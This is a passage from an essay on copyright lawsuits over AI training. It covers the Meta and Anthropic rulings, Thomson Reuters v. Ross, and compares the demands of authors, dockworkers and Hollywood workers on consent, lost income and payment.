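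The later study of self-published books on Amazon fills part of the gap by showing that revenue per human-written book fell in seven of eight genres. But it doesn't show which model wrote the competing books, or how much worse they would have been if the model hadn't been trained on copyrighted novels. Authors would need that evidence to win a lawsuit over lost sales.

Chhabria doubted that AI would hurt the market for memoirs, because people read them for the sake of the person who wrote them. He expected much more harm to spy novels, romances and gardening books. Under his flood argument, process value therefore weakens a writer's claim for damages, because the more readers care about a human author, the fewer sales a machine can take. The argument protects writers such as romance novelists, whose readers, much like buyers of cloth, don't much mind who made the product.

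(He also guessed that people would mind AI more in a novel than in a news article. The Pew poll didn't ask about novels, but news articles fared worse in it than paintings or songs.)

Even authors disagree about these rulings. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) praised Alsup's analysis as thoughtful and well reasoned. A critic quoted by Law360 said Alsup should have asked whether the output served the same purpose as the originals, not whether it looked like them.

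### A search engine for lawyers

The first American appeals court ruling on AI training came in a case about legal research. Editors at Westlaw, a database owned by Thomson Reuters, write short summaries of points of law called headnotes. The startup Ross Intelligence wanted to train a legal search tool on them. Thomson Reuters refused to license the headnotes, and Ross then got the material through another company, according to Thomson Reuters' arguments as summarised in Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use*.

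In February 2025 a trial judge ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that this was not fair use, according to the ABA Journal. Ross appealed, and its lawyer told the Third Circuit (2026) that the ruling "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution". The appeals court upheld the decision on 29 September 2026. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court found Ross had used the headnotes to train a system meant to compete with Westlaw. By then Ross had been closed for five years, and it had blamed its closure on the cost of the lawsuit.

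Lawyers disagree about how far the decision reaches. Madigan (2026), writing for a group that represents copyright owners, thinks the reasoning threatens companies such as OpenAI (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). Mills reads the ruling as rejecting fair use wherever a market for training licences exists or is emerging, which would contradict both California judges. But according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case. The court's decisions also don't bind judges in California.

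Williams (2026) reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that the law was still unsettled in early November 2026. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues in *AI and Copyrights* (2026) that training is fair use and calls the combined lawsuits against OpenAI the most important opportunity yet to resolve the question. Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October, claiming among other things that it had bypassed technical protections on their work.

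### Sorting the demands

| Complaint | Dockworkers | Hollywood writers and actors | Authors in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost income | Limits on machines, minimum staffing, royalties | Better pay, a bar on replacing writers | The flood argument |
| Past work used without consent or pay | Not raised | Part of the actors' demand, if a studio reuses old footage | The main claim |
| Imitation of a named person | Not raised | Consent and pay for an actor's likeness | Not raised against Anthropic |
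| Loss of human authorship | Not raised | Possibly part of the bar on replacing writers | Not a claim they could bring |

Lost income is the only complaint that all three groups made. The dockworkers insisted on a person at each crane because the job pays a wage, and nobody suggested that a container is worth more if a human lifted it.

### Did the loom copy anyone?

People often attribute the different treatment of mills and music generators to consent. On this view, the public accepts the loom because its makers built it themselves, and objects to generative AI because its makers took other people's work. If that is right, the public has no special attachment to human creativity and simply dislikes it when people take things without asking.

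AbuMusab objected that older machines took from workers too. Robot arms copied welders' movements, and nobody asked the welders' permission or paid them a royalty. The dockworkers' rules on new technology still cover staffing and equipment, but not who owns a record of how a good operator handles a crane.

Defenders of the authors reply that engineers copied a skill, while AI companies copied finished works. The court record supports them, since it shows that Anthropic copied whole books many times over and chose them for the kind of writing "an editor would approve of". The engineer took nothing the welder had made, but the company took a book the novelist was selling and didn't buy it.

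This shows that the authors suffered a wrong that the welder did not, but it doesn't show that their income was affected any differently afterwards. A model competes with a novelist because it has learned how novels work, not because it distributes copies of hers. Copyright has never protected a writer's skill at plotting, any more than it protected a welder's steady hand.

Consent is a separate issue from competition. Alsup noted that Anthropic could have hired staff writers to produce examples of good prose. If a company did that, paid them generously and built an equally good model, nobody could complain about consent, but romance novelists would face the same competition from machine-written books. In practice, the model would probably cost more to build or be slightly worse, so requiring consent might slow the arrival of those books without stopping it.

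Dockworkers fought machines as hard as anyone without mentioning consent. Thomson Reuters made consent central to its case and told Law360 that nobody could use its editorial content without it. That content consists of summaries for lawyers, which few people would call art. Consent therefore becomes an issue when a company copies something that belongs to someone else, whether a novel or a legal headnote, and doesn't depend on whether the work is physical or creative.

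Individual consent also protects writers less than it seems to. If a company needs 90 of 100 novelists to train a good model and 90 accept its offer, the ten who refuse will face the same competition without receiving the fee. Their right to refuse gives them almost no power to change the result. The dockworkers had more power because they refused together.

### What money would settle

Payment could settle much of the complaint about past work. Chhabria pointed out that a company that loses on fair use will often just have to buy a licence, and he called the idea that this would stop the technology "ridiculous". Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences for books before it found that individual authors, not publishers, usually held the rights. That budget would come to $100 per book for a million books. Many authors would gladly take $100 for an old novel. Some would refuse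 at any price, and so might an owner like Thomson Reuters, which did not want to help a cheaper rival.

A one-off fee of that size would do much less to make up for lost income. If a romance writer earned 20,000 coins a year and the flood cut that by a quarter, she would lose 5,000 coins every year, whatever she had received for her old books. A continuing payment, like the container royalty or the fund that musicians won after their recording ban, comes closer to matching that loss. It still leaves out people who would have entered the trade later. Chhabria was worried about them when he wrote that AI might stop "the next Agatha Christie" from getting noticed.

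When a machine imitates someone, the right to refuse matters more than the price. One actor might happily sell a studio her digital double for a single film, while another might not want hers to speak lines she hadn't read, however much the studio paid. Offering the second actor money after the film comes out would insult her, even if the amount were generous.

Payment can't resolve the complaint about authorship, because viewers who wanted a person to have written the script still wouldn't get one. Some of the Americans who thought it bad for AI even to help write films may hold that view, while others may have been thinking only of writers' jobs. The pollsters could have told the two groups apart by asking whether AI scripts would still be bad if every writer kept their pay.
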